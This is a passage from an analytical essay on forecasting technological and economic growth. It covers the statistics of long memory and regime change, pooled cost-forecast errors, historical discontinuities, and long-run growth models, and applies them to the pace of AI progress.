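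They also simulated 10,000 artificial series for each of several cases. In one case, the series switched between two averages and had a 99% chance of staying in its current regime each period. Such a series has no long memory, but with 500 observations a standard test falsely detected long memory 91% of the time, when it should have done so 5% of the time. Part of the excess comes from the test itself, which raised false alarms about 13% of the time in series with almost no breaks, but most of it comes from the switching. A long record clears up the confusion only if it contains many switches. When the chance of staying was 95%, so that switches were common, false alarms fell from 46% at 500 observations to 17% at 4,000.

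Long memory is just as easily mistaken for regime change, because a long-memory growth rate can stay above its average for decades and then below it for decades. In 100 years of growth with *d* = 0.3 and no break, the averages of the two halves typically differ by about 0.43 standard deviations of annual growth, compared with about 0.20 if the years were independent. A 5% test that assumes independence would therefore falsely detect a break at the midpoint about 36% of the time, and more often if the analyst also searched for the best break date.

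Economists disagree about how much of the long memory in real data is spurious. Ashley and Patterson (2010) list eight studies that attribute it to unmodelled shifts or other nonlinear behaviour, and one that still found it in a number of cases after modelling the nonlinearity. Diebold and Inoue warn against calling it spurious. They argue that when breaks are rare, the two descriptions are effectively labels for the same phenomenon, and that long memory may be a convenient summary for prediction even if the true process is a series of breaks. That summary is reasonable for someone who makes many forecasts and cares about the average error. It is less useful for a single fast stretch, for which the table above gives 28% or 100% of the excess remaining after ten years, depending on which description is used.

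### What fifteen or twenty points can show

Most technology records are far shorter than the series in these simulations. Farmer and Lafond note that theirs often have only 15 or 20 points, much too few for unit-root tests to be effective. A unit-root test starts from the assumption that shocks are permanent and rejects it only if there is strong evidence against it. Short records rarely provide that evidence, so the test has low power, meaning that it tends not to reject the assumption even when it is false.

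Arltová and Fedorová (2016), in *Selection of Unit Root Test on the Basis of Length*, ran tests for permanent shocks on artificial series in which every shock was temporary. With 25 observations, the most common test correctly identified the shocks as temporary at best about 70% of the time, and only when less than 15% of a shock survived to the next period. When more than 30% survived, the test was wrong more often than right. Even 100 observations are too few if shocks fade slowly. In Campbell and Perron's simulations, where 90% of a shock survived each period, two standard tests identified it as temporary in only 29% and 25% of cases. When 98% survived, they rejected permanence hardly more often than when shocks were permanent.

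Collecting data more often barely helps, because a test's power depends mainly on the span of time the record covers, as Campbell and Perron explain. Weekly measurements over seven years can't show whether deviations fade over a decade. METR's time-horizon record starts with models from 2019, so testing more models from the same years would make the existing points more precise but add little information about slow reversion. However, a longer span is more likely to include a break, and an unrecognised break makes temporary shocks look permanent.

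Gonzalo and Lee (1996) found that the ordinary *t*-test for how strongly one period depends on the last does about as badly as unit-root tests, and in many situations worse. Campbell and Perron give a more basic reason for pessimism, which is that for any series with temporary shocks, there is one with permanent shocks that looks almost identical over a finite record, and vice versa.

Pooling many short series doesn't make the tests reliable. Mravak (2023), in *A Monte Carlo study on the size and power*, tried five tests designed for pooled data and advised against using them on records shorter than 30 periods. With 30 series of 10 points each, one popular test rejected permanent shocks 95% of the time when the shocks were in fact permanent. Trends, which nearly every technology record has, make temporary shocks harder to detect. With 30 series of 30 points each, the best-performing test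 detected temporary shocks almost every time if the series had no trend, but only 17% of the time if they did.

Pooling works better for comparing forecasts. Farmer and Lafond pick a past date, forecast from the data available then, record the error, and repeat this for many dates and technologies. They assume that all the technologies follow the same kind of random process, each with its own average rate and volatility. We can learn little about one technology from twenty data points, but thousands of forecast errors can show which rule predicts better and how wrong it tends to be. The method also accounts for any abrupt changes in trend that nobody has identified, because the error record includes the forecasts that missed them.

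This approach does not identify the true model, but the true model may not give the best forecasts. Campbell and Perron simulated 5,000 series in which shocks were temporary but 98% of each survived to the next period. At 20 periods ahead, forecasts that wrongly treated the shocks as permanent had a mean squared error of 21.6, compared with 28.0 for forecasts from a fitted trend line, which was the correct kind of model. The trend line did worse because its height and slope are hard to estimate from 100 points. When a tiny part of each shock was permanent, the trend line gave better forecasts even though it was the wrong model.

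Pooled errors are less informative when the series are less independent. Fifty AI benchmarks provide far fewer separate tests of a forecasting rule than fifty technologies from different industries, because the same few companies' models determine the scores on all the benchmarks, and one advance in training can raise every curve at once. The pool also has to contain cases like the one in question. If few of its technologies ever helped to improve themselves, its errors are weak evidence of how well the rule would forecast a technology that might.

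Knowledge of the mechanism can fill some of these gaps. It makes level reversion hard to believe for AI ability, a conclusion that no unit-root test on seven years of data could have established. It can also support the claim that a trend broke, if the cause is known independently of the curve. But a plausible cause is easy to find afterwards. Christiano mentions the 1964 tax cut, the oil shock and the financial deregulation of the 1980s as events that might each have bent the trend in American output, but the data supported none of them.

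An explanation for a change in trend is more useful when it also predicts something else. If the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning caused the faster AI progress since 2024, progress should slow when that expansion slows. If AI's contribution to AI research caused it, progress should keep accelerating, and researchers should be getting measurably more done with the same computing power.

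## What the records of past technologies show

Costs are the best-recorded feature of past technologies and provide the most systematic evidence of what happens after unexpectedly fast or slow progress. Farmer and Lafond collected 66 yearly cost series, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene, and tested how well each technology's past predicted its future. When a technology improved faster than expected, it generally seemed to keep the extra gain and soon return to its usual rate of improvement. But longer records of computing, and histories of sudden jumps in performance, show that the usual rate can change, sometimes more than tenfold.

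### Forecasts from 53 cost records

Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. At every possible date, they averaged the last five yearly changes in the natural logarithm of cost, where a change of −0.10 is a fall of about 10%, and projected that average forward from the latest cost. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

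Some technologies are much more erratic than others, so they divided each error by the technology's volatility *K*, the standard deviation of its yearly changes. If costs follow a random walk with drift and the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead, made from *m* past changes, is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year, and the second comes from error in the estimated slope. An average of *m* changes typically misses the true slope by *K*/√*m*, which adds that much error to the forecast every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. For a 20-year forecast from five changes, they are 20 and 80, so four-fifths of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the slope.

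The real errors grew in roughly this way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond could match them by letting part of each shock carry over into the following year:

change in year t = μ + v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

Here *μ* is the technology's average yearly change, *v(t)* is the new shock, and *θ* is the share of the shock that carries over to the next year. A *θ* of 0.63 matched best. A shock of 0.10 moves the cost by 0.10 in the first year and a further 0.063 in the second, so the long-run level moves by 1.63 times the original shock. From the third year on, the expected slope returns to *μ*. Apart from the one-year carryover, this is the random walk with drift, in which gains in level persist and the slope reverts.

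The echo of 0.63 also explains why the squared errors roughly double. Over long horizons, it multiplies each shock's effect on the squared error by 1.63², or 2.66. The errors are scaled by the variance of the yearly changes, which the echo multiplies by 1 + 0.63², or 1.40. The scaled squared errors are therefore 2.66/1.40, or 1.9, times as large as they would be without the echo.

Farmer and Lafond also varied the number of past changes used in each forecast. The errors shrank as that number grew from 4 to 16, about as much as they should if each technology's slope were constant. If slopes had often shifted to new values, older data would have made the forecasts worse, and using only a few recent changes would have worked best. They stopped at 16 because fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough for more, but the pattern was similar up to 35, with only five technologies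 left. For these technologies, the long-run average was a better guide to the future than the latest few years, even after an unusually fast stretch.

### How much the cost records can settle

Long memory would make forecast errors grow faster with the horizon. Farmer and Lafond had thought long memory plausible, but they found no strong support for it in the error growth and did not investigate further. Comparing errors across horizons can rule out strong long memory more easily than mild. For forecasts based on five past changes, moving from a one-year to a 20-year horizon multiplies the expected squared error by about 83 if shocks are independent, 147 if *θ* is 0.63, and 155 if growth has mild long memory, with a Hurst exponent of 0.7. Noisy data could hardly distinguish 147 from 155, although only long memory would give a forecaster reason to expect extra growth ten years after a surprise.

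The meaning of the 0.63 is also uncertain. Farmer and Lafond also estimated *θ* directly from each technology's record and, after leaving out eight unreliable results, got an average of only 0.27. Many of their figures are yearly averages, and averaging can create correlation where none exists. If a cost follows a random walk with independent daily shocks, successive changes in its yearly average have a correlation of about 0.25, which corresponds to a *θ* of 0.27. The direct estimates might therefore reflect no real carry-over. The larger value needed to match the forecast errors could come from poor estimates in short records, or from slopes that do change a little.

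The choice of technologies favours stable slopes. Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 technologies, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole record. A technology that got cheaper for ten years and more expensive for the next ten would probably have been dropped, even though a forecaster in the tenth year would have had good reason to expect further progress. The pooled errors therefore understate the risk that an improving technology stops improving.

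The technologies in the sample are also very different from AI. Of the 53, 39 are chemicals or metals, and only five had costs that fell faster than about 12% a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Long records supply far more forecasts than short ones. Under Farmer and Lafond's counting rule, the 79-year record of American milk accounts for a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts and nearly half of those made 20 years ahead. They found broadly the same results when they gave every technology equal weight or repeatedly removed half the technologies at random, so milk does not drive the main pattern, but there is little independent evidence behind the longest forecasts.

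Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but over longer periods costs tended to fall somewhat less than forecast. This could mean that cost declines gradually slow as technologies mature, though few data series are long enough to test this.

Costs may instead depend on experience rather than time. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by a fixed percentage, so a surge in production would make costs fall faster each year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) tested this rule against simple time trends and found that it forecast only slightly better. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. This is expected if production grows at a steady rate, because the two rules then give nearly the same forecasts. The near tie is therefore weak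 evidence about what a sudden surge in production or investment would do, which is the case that matters most for AI.

Later research has kept the same general approach. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of work on time-series models of performance at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET Oxford). *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to the spread of technologies along S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. Growth along an S-curve slows as the market fills up, so the growth rate has no fixed average to return to. INET Oxford now plans to study how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve.

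### A ten-year forecast for transistors

For transistors, a fast-moving technology, the method uses 38 yearly costs, which give 37 changes. The average change *μ* is −0.50, meaning that the cost fell by about 39% a year, and the volatility *K* is 0.24.

Ten years at −0.50 add up to −5, so the median forecast is that the cost falls by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The margin of error depends on a version of the earlier formula that includes the carry-over:

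A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

standard deviation of the forecast = K × √(A / (1 + θ²))

With *θ* = 0.63, *m* = 37 and *τ* = 10, *A* is 32.1 and the standard deviation is 0.24 × 4.79 = 1.15. This is on a log scale, so it corresponds to a factor of e^1.15, or about 3.2. The cost therefore has about a two in three chance of falling by between 47-fold and 470-fold.

The same margin looks smaller in years. At the usual rate of 0.50 a year, a margin of 1.15 equals 2.3 years of progress. If some milestone required transistors to become 148 times cheaper, a forecaster would expect it in ten years and would typically be wrong by two or three years.

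A single surprise moves that date only slightly. Suppose costs end this year 18% below the forecast, a shock of −0.20. The echo adds another −0.126 next year, which leaves costs permanently 28% below the old path and brings the milestone forward by about eight months.

A shorter record makes the forecast much less certain. With only five past changes and the same volatility, the standard deviation rises to 1.71, which corresponds to a factor of 5.5, or about 3.4 years of progress. METR's seven-year record of time horizons is closer to this case.

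Transistors were also unusually steady for how fast they improved. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also tended to fluctuate more, and Farmer and Lafond fitted the line *K* = 0.02 − 0.76*μ*. That line gives a volatility of 0.40 for a technology improving as fast as the transistor. A ten-year forecast based on 37 changes would then have a standard deviation of about 3.8 years of progress. Farmer and Lafond did not know why fast technologies fluctuate more, but they suggested that riskier investment may bring higher returns or that rapid improvement may amplify every disturbance.

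### Computing trends that changed slope

Farmer and Lafond found clear breaks in some of their series but concluded that such breaks were too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. They also note that the cost of building coal-fired power stations fell for a long time and then began to rise around 1980.

Longer records of computing fit a constant growth rate less well. William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared machines with calculation by hand and found a major break around the Second World War, after which progress was much faster. Béla Nagy and co-authors (2011), in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six records of storage, transmission and calculation, most of them going back to the nineteenth century. They rejected a constant growth rate for all six but could not reject a model in which doubling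 times shorten. Based on these studies, Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant exponential rate may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. Their own hardware series are all shorter than that, so a slow acceleration could easily go unnoticed in them.

Computing may have grown faster than exponentially over two centuries because each gain made the next one easier, or because the growth rate rose once, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones, and then stayed roughly constant. A smooth accelerating curve can fit either history. The break that Nordhaus found suggests a single rise, which gives no reason to expect that doubling times will keep shrinking.

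Semiconductor prices provide a more recent test. In the second half of the 1990s, quality-adjusted prices began to fall much faster, and the economist Dale Jorgenson linked this to chipmakers bringing out a new generation every two years instead of every three. If each generation doubles the number of transistors in a given area, that change raises yearly growth in transistor density from 26% to 41%. Official figures showed the price declines slowing sharply in the 2000s, and in 2015 Intel said its cycle had stretched to about two and a half years. This looks like slope reversion, since improvement slowed but the earlier gains remained. Some of the slowdown may be measurement error, however. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that the official index left out much of the later improvement because Intel stopped cutting the list prices of older chips when new ones came out.

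The growth rate of processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, changed more abruptly. The first desktop processors to reach 1 gigahertz, or a billion cycles a second, went on sale in March 2000. By November 2004 Intel was selling one that ran at 3.8 gigahertz, which implies a doubling every 29 months. Twenty years later the fastest desktop chips ran at about 6 gigahertz, but at the old pace they would have passed 1,000. Growth slowed because shrinking a transistor no longer reduced its power use in proportion, so faster clocks made chips too hot. The slowdown was lasting, so the long-run average growth rate, which predicted the 53 cost records well, would have greatly overestimated later clock speeds.

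Processor clock speed stalled while transistor counts kept rising. Designers used the extra transistors to add cores, so software that could split its work between cores kept getting faster. One measure of a technology can therefore hit a physical limit while a closely related one stays on trend. A forecaster who treated clock speed as a measure of computing in general would have predicted a much broader slowdown than occurred.

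Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, offer an explanation of why slopes can be stable for decades yet range from 3% to 65% a year across the fields that researchers have measured. In their model, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, which produces exponential growth in every field. Each field's rate depends on how much a change to one component disturbs the others, and on how performance varies with a design feature such as size. If the model is right, a field's slope should last as long as its basic design does, and should change when a different kind of device takes over or when the relation between size and performance breaks down, as it did for clock speed.

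### What happened after sudden jumps

The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which a technology departed abruptly from its past trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends and measures each jump by how many years early the new level arrived. For example, if a quantity has been growing by two units a year and then jumps from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five. That is a discontinuity of 95 years.

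The group found 88 jumps of more than ten years, of which 39 exceeded a century. Many of these meant little because the data were so noisy or sparse. Only 14 were both larger than a century and clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons.

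Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain them, so it treats the figure as a rough upper bound for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, counts 12 of 50 technologies as having had a big discontinuity. It also considers the possibility that only a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8%.

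Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, also checked growth rates, which can't be inferred from jumps alone. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress at some point. In 14 of the 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace concluded that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but warned that this was a quick observation that needed checking. The table lists the cases for which AI Impacts or Grace reports a rate before and after.

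| Trend | Around the time of | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | A new ceramic material, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Land speed record | First jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years |
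| Brightest artificial light | Argon flashes, 1943 | About 0.5% a year | About 90% a year |

None of these trends went straight back to its old rate, whereas surprises in the cost records left the slope almost unchanged. The difference probably comes from the kind of surprise studied. Farmer and Lafond pooled all the ordinary fluctuations of a technology, while AI Impacts looked for the most dramatic events, many of which involved a new kind of device.

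Grace's account of the transatlantic flight shows how a new device can make a record jump and then rise faster than before. Aircraft speeds were rising faster than ship speeds, but until 1919 no aircraft could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean without stopping. Once aircraft had the range, years of improvement in their speed showed up in the transatlantic record at once. The crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner, and from then on the record could rise as quickly as aircraft speeds did. The first intercontinental missiles overtook aircraft in a similar way in 1957. That jump was predictable from the speed and range of rockets, though not from earlier transatlantic records.

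However, the method could explain part of the link between jumps and slopes. Suppose a trend rises by 1 unit a year, then steepens to 20 units a year without any jump, and the next record comes two years later. The new record is 40 units higher, which AI Impacts would count as a 38-year discontinuity. Sparse data can therefore make a change in slope look like a jump, so the coincidence in 14 of 15 trends is weaker evidence than it seems.

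The new slopes also varied greatly in how long they lasted. Grace's figure for light is an average over 65 years, as lasers became more intense. The airspeed record rose rapidly for a while, but the one set in 1976 stood for the next half-century. The tallest structures took about 7,000 years to rise from 5 metres to 13, and then five Egyptian pyramids raised the record to 146.5 metres in about a century. Nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. This wasn't level reversion, because even at its old percentage rate, the old trend would have needed about 18,000 years to catch up.

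The size of naval ships is a rare historical example of a curve that seemed to be heading for infinity. The Royal Navy's largest warships grew faster and faster up to the 1860s. Their tonnage made 11 jumps of more than ten years' growth relative to linear or exponential trends, but none relative to a hyperbola that reached infinity in the late 1860s. In 1858, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for some forty years. The hyperbola fit two centuries of growth well but failed as a forecast, perhaps because ships ran into a limit of engineering or demand that had not mattered at smaller sizes.

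Levels of performance sometimes fall back. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858 and then failed, so messages had to go by ship again until another cable succeeded in 1866. People still knew how to send telegrams, but sending them across the Atlantic depended on a single cable. Most of AI Impacts' trends would not show such losses, because they track the best performance ever achieved, which cannot go down.

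The two AI trends in the collection were smooth. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. The error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest also made no such jump in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep-learning boom, won. However, the contest had only two earlier years of results to set a trend. Two examples are also too few to show that progress in AI is generally smoother than in other technologies.

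### Patent counts

Patent records are longer and more detailed than most records of performance, but patent counts don't measure how much each invention improved performance. They are closer to a measure of research effort, and growth in effort can speed up without progress speeding up.

The high Hurst exponents that Daizadeh found in American patent applications probably reflected their rising trend. Daizadeh also calculated each exponent from all the data since 1977, so once it was close to 1 it tended to stay there. More usefully, the counts became stable after one round of differencing, as a random walk with drift would. This agrees with the cost records.

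AI patents show more sign of a regime change. In *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026) gathered about 258,000 inventions in core AI, 51,000 in traditional robotics and 7,600 in robots that use AI, and used the Bai–Perron method to look for breaks between 1980 and 2018. In core AI and AI-enabled robots, the breaks clustered in 2010 and 2011 across most fields of technology. Traditional robots had several much earlier breaks, including in mechanical engineering in 1991 and in physics and electricity in 1999. This suggests that something particular to AI changed, since a general increase in patenting should have affected both kinds of robot at the same time.

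The cause is less clear. Guidetti and colleagues consider the timing consistent with the spread of modern AI techniques, but they looked for matching events only after they had found the dates. The breaks come a year or two before AlexNet's victory, so either the change began earlier or the dates are imprecise. Breaks in many fields at once are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a single wave of AI research would show up in all of them. The data end in 2018, seven or eight years after the break. That is long enough to show that AI patenting did not immediately drop back to its old pace, but too short to distinguish a permanently higher growth rate from a boom that fades over a decade or two.

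## What the history of economic growth can and cannot support

Several writers have used records of economic growth going back thousands or millions of years to forecast an AI takeoff. In these forecasts, takeoff speed means how quickly economic growth accelerates. Some writers expect a sudden jump to a new growth rate, some expect continuous acceleration, and others expect output per person to keep growing at about 2% a year, as it has in the United States since the nineteenth century.

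### A sequence of growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes two million years of world output as three eras of steady exponential growth, based on foraging, farming and industry. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
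| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144-fold |

Hanson's premises are that output grows at a constant rate within each growth mode, that each new mode has been more than 100 times faster than the last, and that the next transition, if one is possible, will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought the transition was likely within a century. In statistical terms, it would be a regime change, with the growth rate persisting at one level before it and at another after it.

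The late date for industry comes from the formula that joins an old mode *x* to a new mode *y*:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The larger *a* is, the more abrupt the switch. Hanson estimated it at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry, so in 1998 the world was still partway through the industrial transition and output was doubling about every 15 years.

The forecast depends heavily on this formula. Hanson also tried simply adding the modes together, which required a fourth mode between farming and industry. This version fit the past about as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7% for the preferred version, but it put the next doubling time anywhere from about three weeks to four years. The two versions' forecasts differ by a factor of up to 160.

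The timing is even less certain. If the industrial mode multiplied output as much as foraging or farming did, its successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. When Hanson refitted the preferred version to data ending in 1900, it predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, but actual growth was 37-fold.

Hanson's argument rests on two transitions in world output, plus one from brain size to output that Hanson admits is not directly comparable. The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is narrow only because three ratios happen to be similar. As a possible mechanism, Hanson suggests that a faster mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. The new mode would then start as a small, fast-growing sector. But Hanson also notes that such sectors almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy begins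 to limit them, so rapid growth in one industry, including AI, is weak evidence that a new mode has begun.

### Growth that feeds itself

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the same history without separate modes. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves faster when there are more people. He also assumed that better technology lets the population grow until income per person returns to subsistence. Together, these assumptions imply that the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size.

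David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applied a more general version to world output:

growth rate = s × output^B

Growth is exponential if *B* is zero and hyperbolic if *B* is positive, in which case output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55 using data from 10,000 BC to 2019 and allowing for random shocks. At that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and takes 32% less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic used the same self-reinforcing rule for AI time horizons, but with each doubling taking 10% less time.

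In Roodman's model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. On a smooth path to that date, the world economy would begin a four-year doubling around 2034 and its first one-year doubling around 2044. This would be a slow takeoff by Paul Christiano's definition. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. In a simulation where production uses up natural resources, the same equations lead to a collapse, and Roodman concludes that the economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

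Kremer found that among societies isolated from one another, those that began with more people later had faster growth in technology and population. This gives the mechanism some support that doesn't depend on fitting a curve.

The hyperbola has been a poor forecast, however. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and jokingly predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola for output reached infinity in 2004. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) gives a median date of 2031 for infinite output when it uses only data up to 2000, and 2047 when it adds 19 more years of data.

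If world output had followed a smooth path from its 2000 level to infinity in 2031, it would have grown about fivefold by 2019, but it only doubled. Hanson's preferred formula implies growth of about 2.7-fold over the same years. A constant growth rate, with output still doubling every 15 years, would have given 2.4-fold, the closest of the three forecasts. Hanson's data include an allowance for better products that Roodman leaves out, but adding it would raise actual growth only to about 2.3-fold.

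Growth probably slowed because one link in Kremer's loop broke. Richer families now have fewer children, so extra output no longer produces extra inventors as it once did. Kremer's fuller model allows for this by letting population growth fall once incomes are high. A simple hyperbola has no term for this decline, and world growth has fallen increasingly far below Roodman's predictions since 1960.

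### What the ancient data can decide

Hanson's modes and Roodman's hyperbola both fit the long rise in output closely, but they lead to different forecasts. The hyperbola implies that growth should already be faster than it is, while with separate modes, growth could stay steady for generations and then jump.

In Hanson's comparison, a sequence of exponential growth modes fits the data much better than a hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%. But the modes have eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has three, and this hyperbola made no allowance for random shocks. Roodman included shocks and found that actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. But when he predicted each date from earlier data alone, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so the industrial revolution looks like a regime change even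 relative to an accelerating trend.

The data for earlier periods are too poor to distinguish a step from a smooth curve. Historians have estimates of ancient populations but hardly any of ancient incomes. Roodman assumed an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC and filled the gaps before 1500 by letting income rise in proportion with population on a logarithmic scale. Income in the series therefore falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised incomes in Europe. DeLong (1998), whose output series Hanson used, estimated early incomes from population growth, using a relationship observed in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

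The main datasets also share sources. DeLong took population figures from Kremer, who took most of the older ones from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison also drew heavily on that atlas for dates before 1500. So agreement between these series is weak evidence that they are right.

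Kremer's table shows how much an apparent jump in growth can depend on one number. It puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 5 million in 5000 BC and 7 million in 4000 BC. With these figures, the growth rate becomes 7.5 times higher after 5000 BC, which looks like the sudden arrival of farming. If the middle figure were 6 million, the rate would only about double. That 20% change is well within the margin of error Roodman uses for this period, which is over 75%.

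The general acceleration is better supported. Roodman raised and lowered the old output figures by as much as a factor of 2.7, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this test shifted all the old figures in the same direction, so it couldn't show whether growth rose smoothly or in steps.

### Steady growth at the frontier

People who expect AI to have modest effects often start from the United States, which has been at or near the technological frontier for over a century. They argue that American income per person has grown at almost the same rate through electrification, the car and the computer, so growth will probably stay near that rate after AI. This argument assumes that income per person follows a fixed trend line on a logarithmic scale.

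In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), the economist Charles Jones fitted this line to the years 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The prediction was only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year in the earlier period and 1.75% afterwards. Roodman describes the corresponding forecast for the world as total growth of 2.5% a year or less this century, as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up.

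After the Great Depression, American income returned to its earlier trend line, which is level reversion. Such a return is easier to explain after a depression than after a technological advance, because the idle factories and workers were still there to be used again.

The historical record is weaker evidence for constant growth than it appears. Jones compared growth in 1880–1929 with growth in 1950–1987 and found a difference of 0.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.69 to +1.88, so growth could have doubled without the test detecting it. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), he called the constant trend only an approximation, since growth was 2.20% in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.74% after 1970.

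Thomas Philippon argues that a constant percentage is the wrong norm altogether. His subject is total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In the usual model it grows by a fixed percentage, while in Philippon's it grows by a fixed amount:

A(t + n) = A(t) + b × n

Philippon and two co-authors, including a different Jones, tested both models in *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026). Since 1947, American productivity has risen each year by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. The same addition is a smaller percentage of a higher level, so the growth rate falls from 2.5% at first to 1.25% after 40 years and 1% after 60. Across 23 countries, ten-year forecasts from the percentage model had errors 30% to 60% larger than those from the additive model.

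On this evidence, a forecaster who expects productivity to return to normal should expect its percentage growth to keep falling. Income per person can grow more steadily than productivity for a time, because the economy also accumulates capital.

But the additive model does not rule out a sudden change. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that the yearly additions became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Neither model could have predicted the 1930 break from earlier data, and both gave forecasts for the 1950s that were far too low. Productivity growth could change again soon even if it has been additive for 90 years, but three breaks in under four centuries are too few to predict when.

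### When fast-growing countries slow down

The case that growth rates revert to the mean is strongest in comparisons between countries. Pritchett and Summers found a correlation of only 0.24 to 0.36 between a country's growth in one decade and its growth in the next, so past growth explained 6% to 13% of the variation in later growth.

They also examined 28 episodes in which income per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years, and median growth in the period that followed was 2.1%, close to the world average. Of the 21 episodes that had ended, 19 ended in a slowdown. The two exceptions were South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991, where growth rose further. The nine-year median is rough because the method excludes episodes shorter than eight years and seven of the 28 had not ended.

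One objection is that most of these countries were catching up. They could grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that richer countries already had, and this became harder as the gap closed. A company developing the most advanced AI has nobody ahead of it to copy, so the comparison would better suit a company that is copying the leaders.

Pritchett and Summers found that very fast growth predicted a slowdown better than high income did, and that having less room to catch up explains little of why fast growth tends to slow. For a country with China's 2011 income and average growth, they estimated a 4.5% chance of a slowdown. That chance rose only to 5.7% if income was $20,000 per person instead, but to 14.4% if growth was at China's rate instead.

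Pritchett and Summers suggest a political explanation for China and India, where investors rely on understandings with officials that can break down suddenly. AI development could also lose its investors, but the causes and the odds would be different. They also point out that leading economies have long grown very steadily. Frontier countries are the closer match for a frontier technology, and they show little of the boom and collapse found elsewhere.

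It is also unclear what average AI progress would return to. A country that stops growing at 8% can fall back towards the 2% typical of countries. For AI, the average could be its own rate before 2024, the rate for computing, or the rate for all technologies, and these differ greatly. The evidence from countries is a good reason to doubt that an exceptional rate will last for decades, but it is little help in predicting the rate that follows.

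### More researchers without faster growth

Jones's evidence on research bears more directly on AI, since many takeoff forecasts assume that a large increase in research effort will make technology improve faster. Several leading theories of the early 1990s also assumed this, with equations in which doubling the number of researchers doubled the growth rate of productivity.

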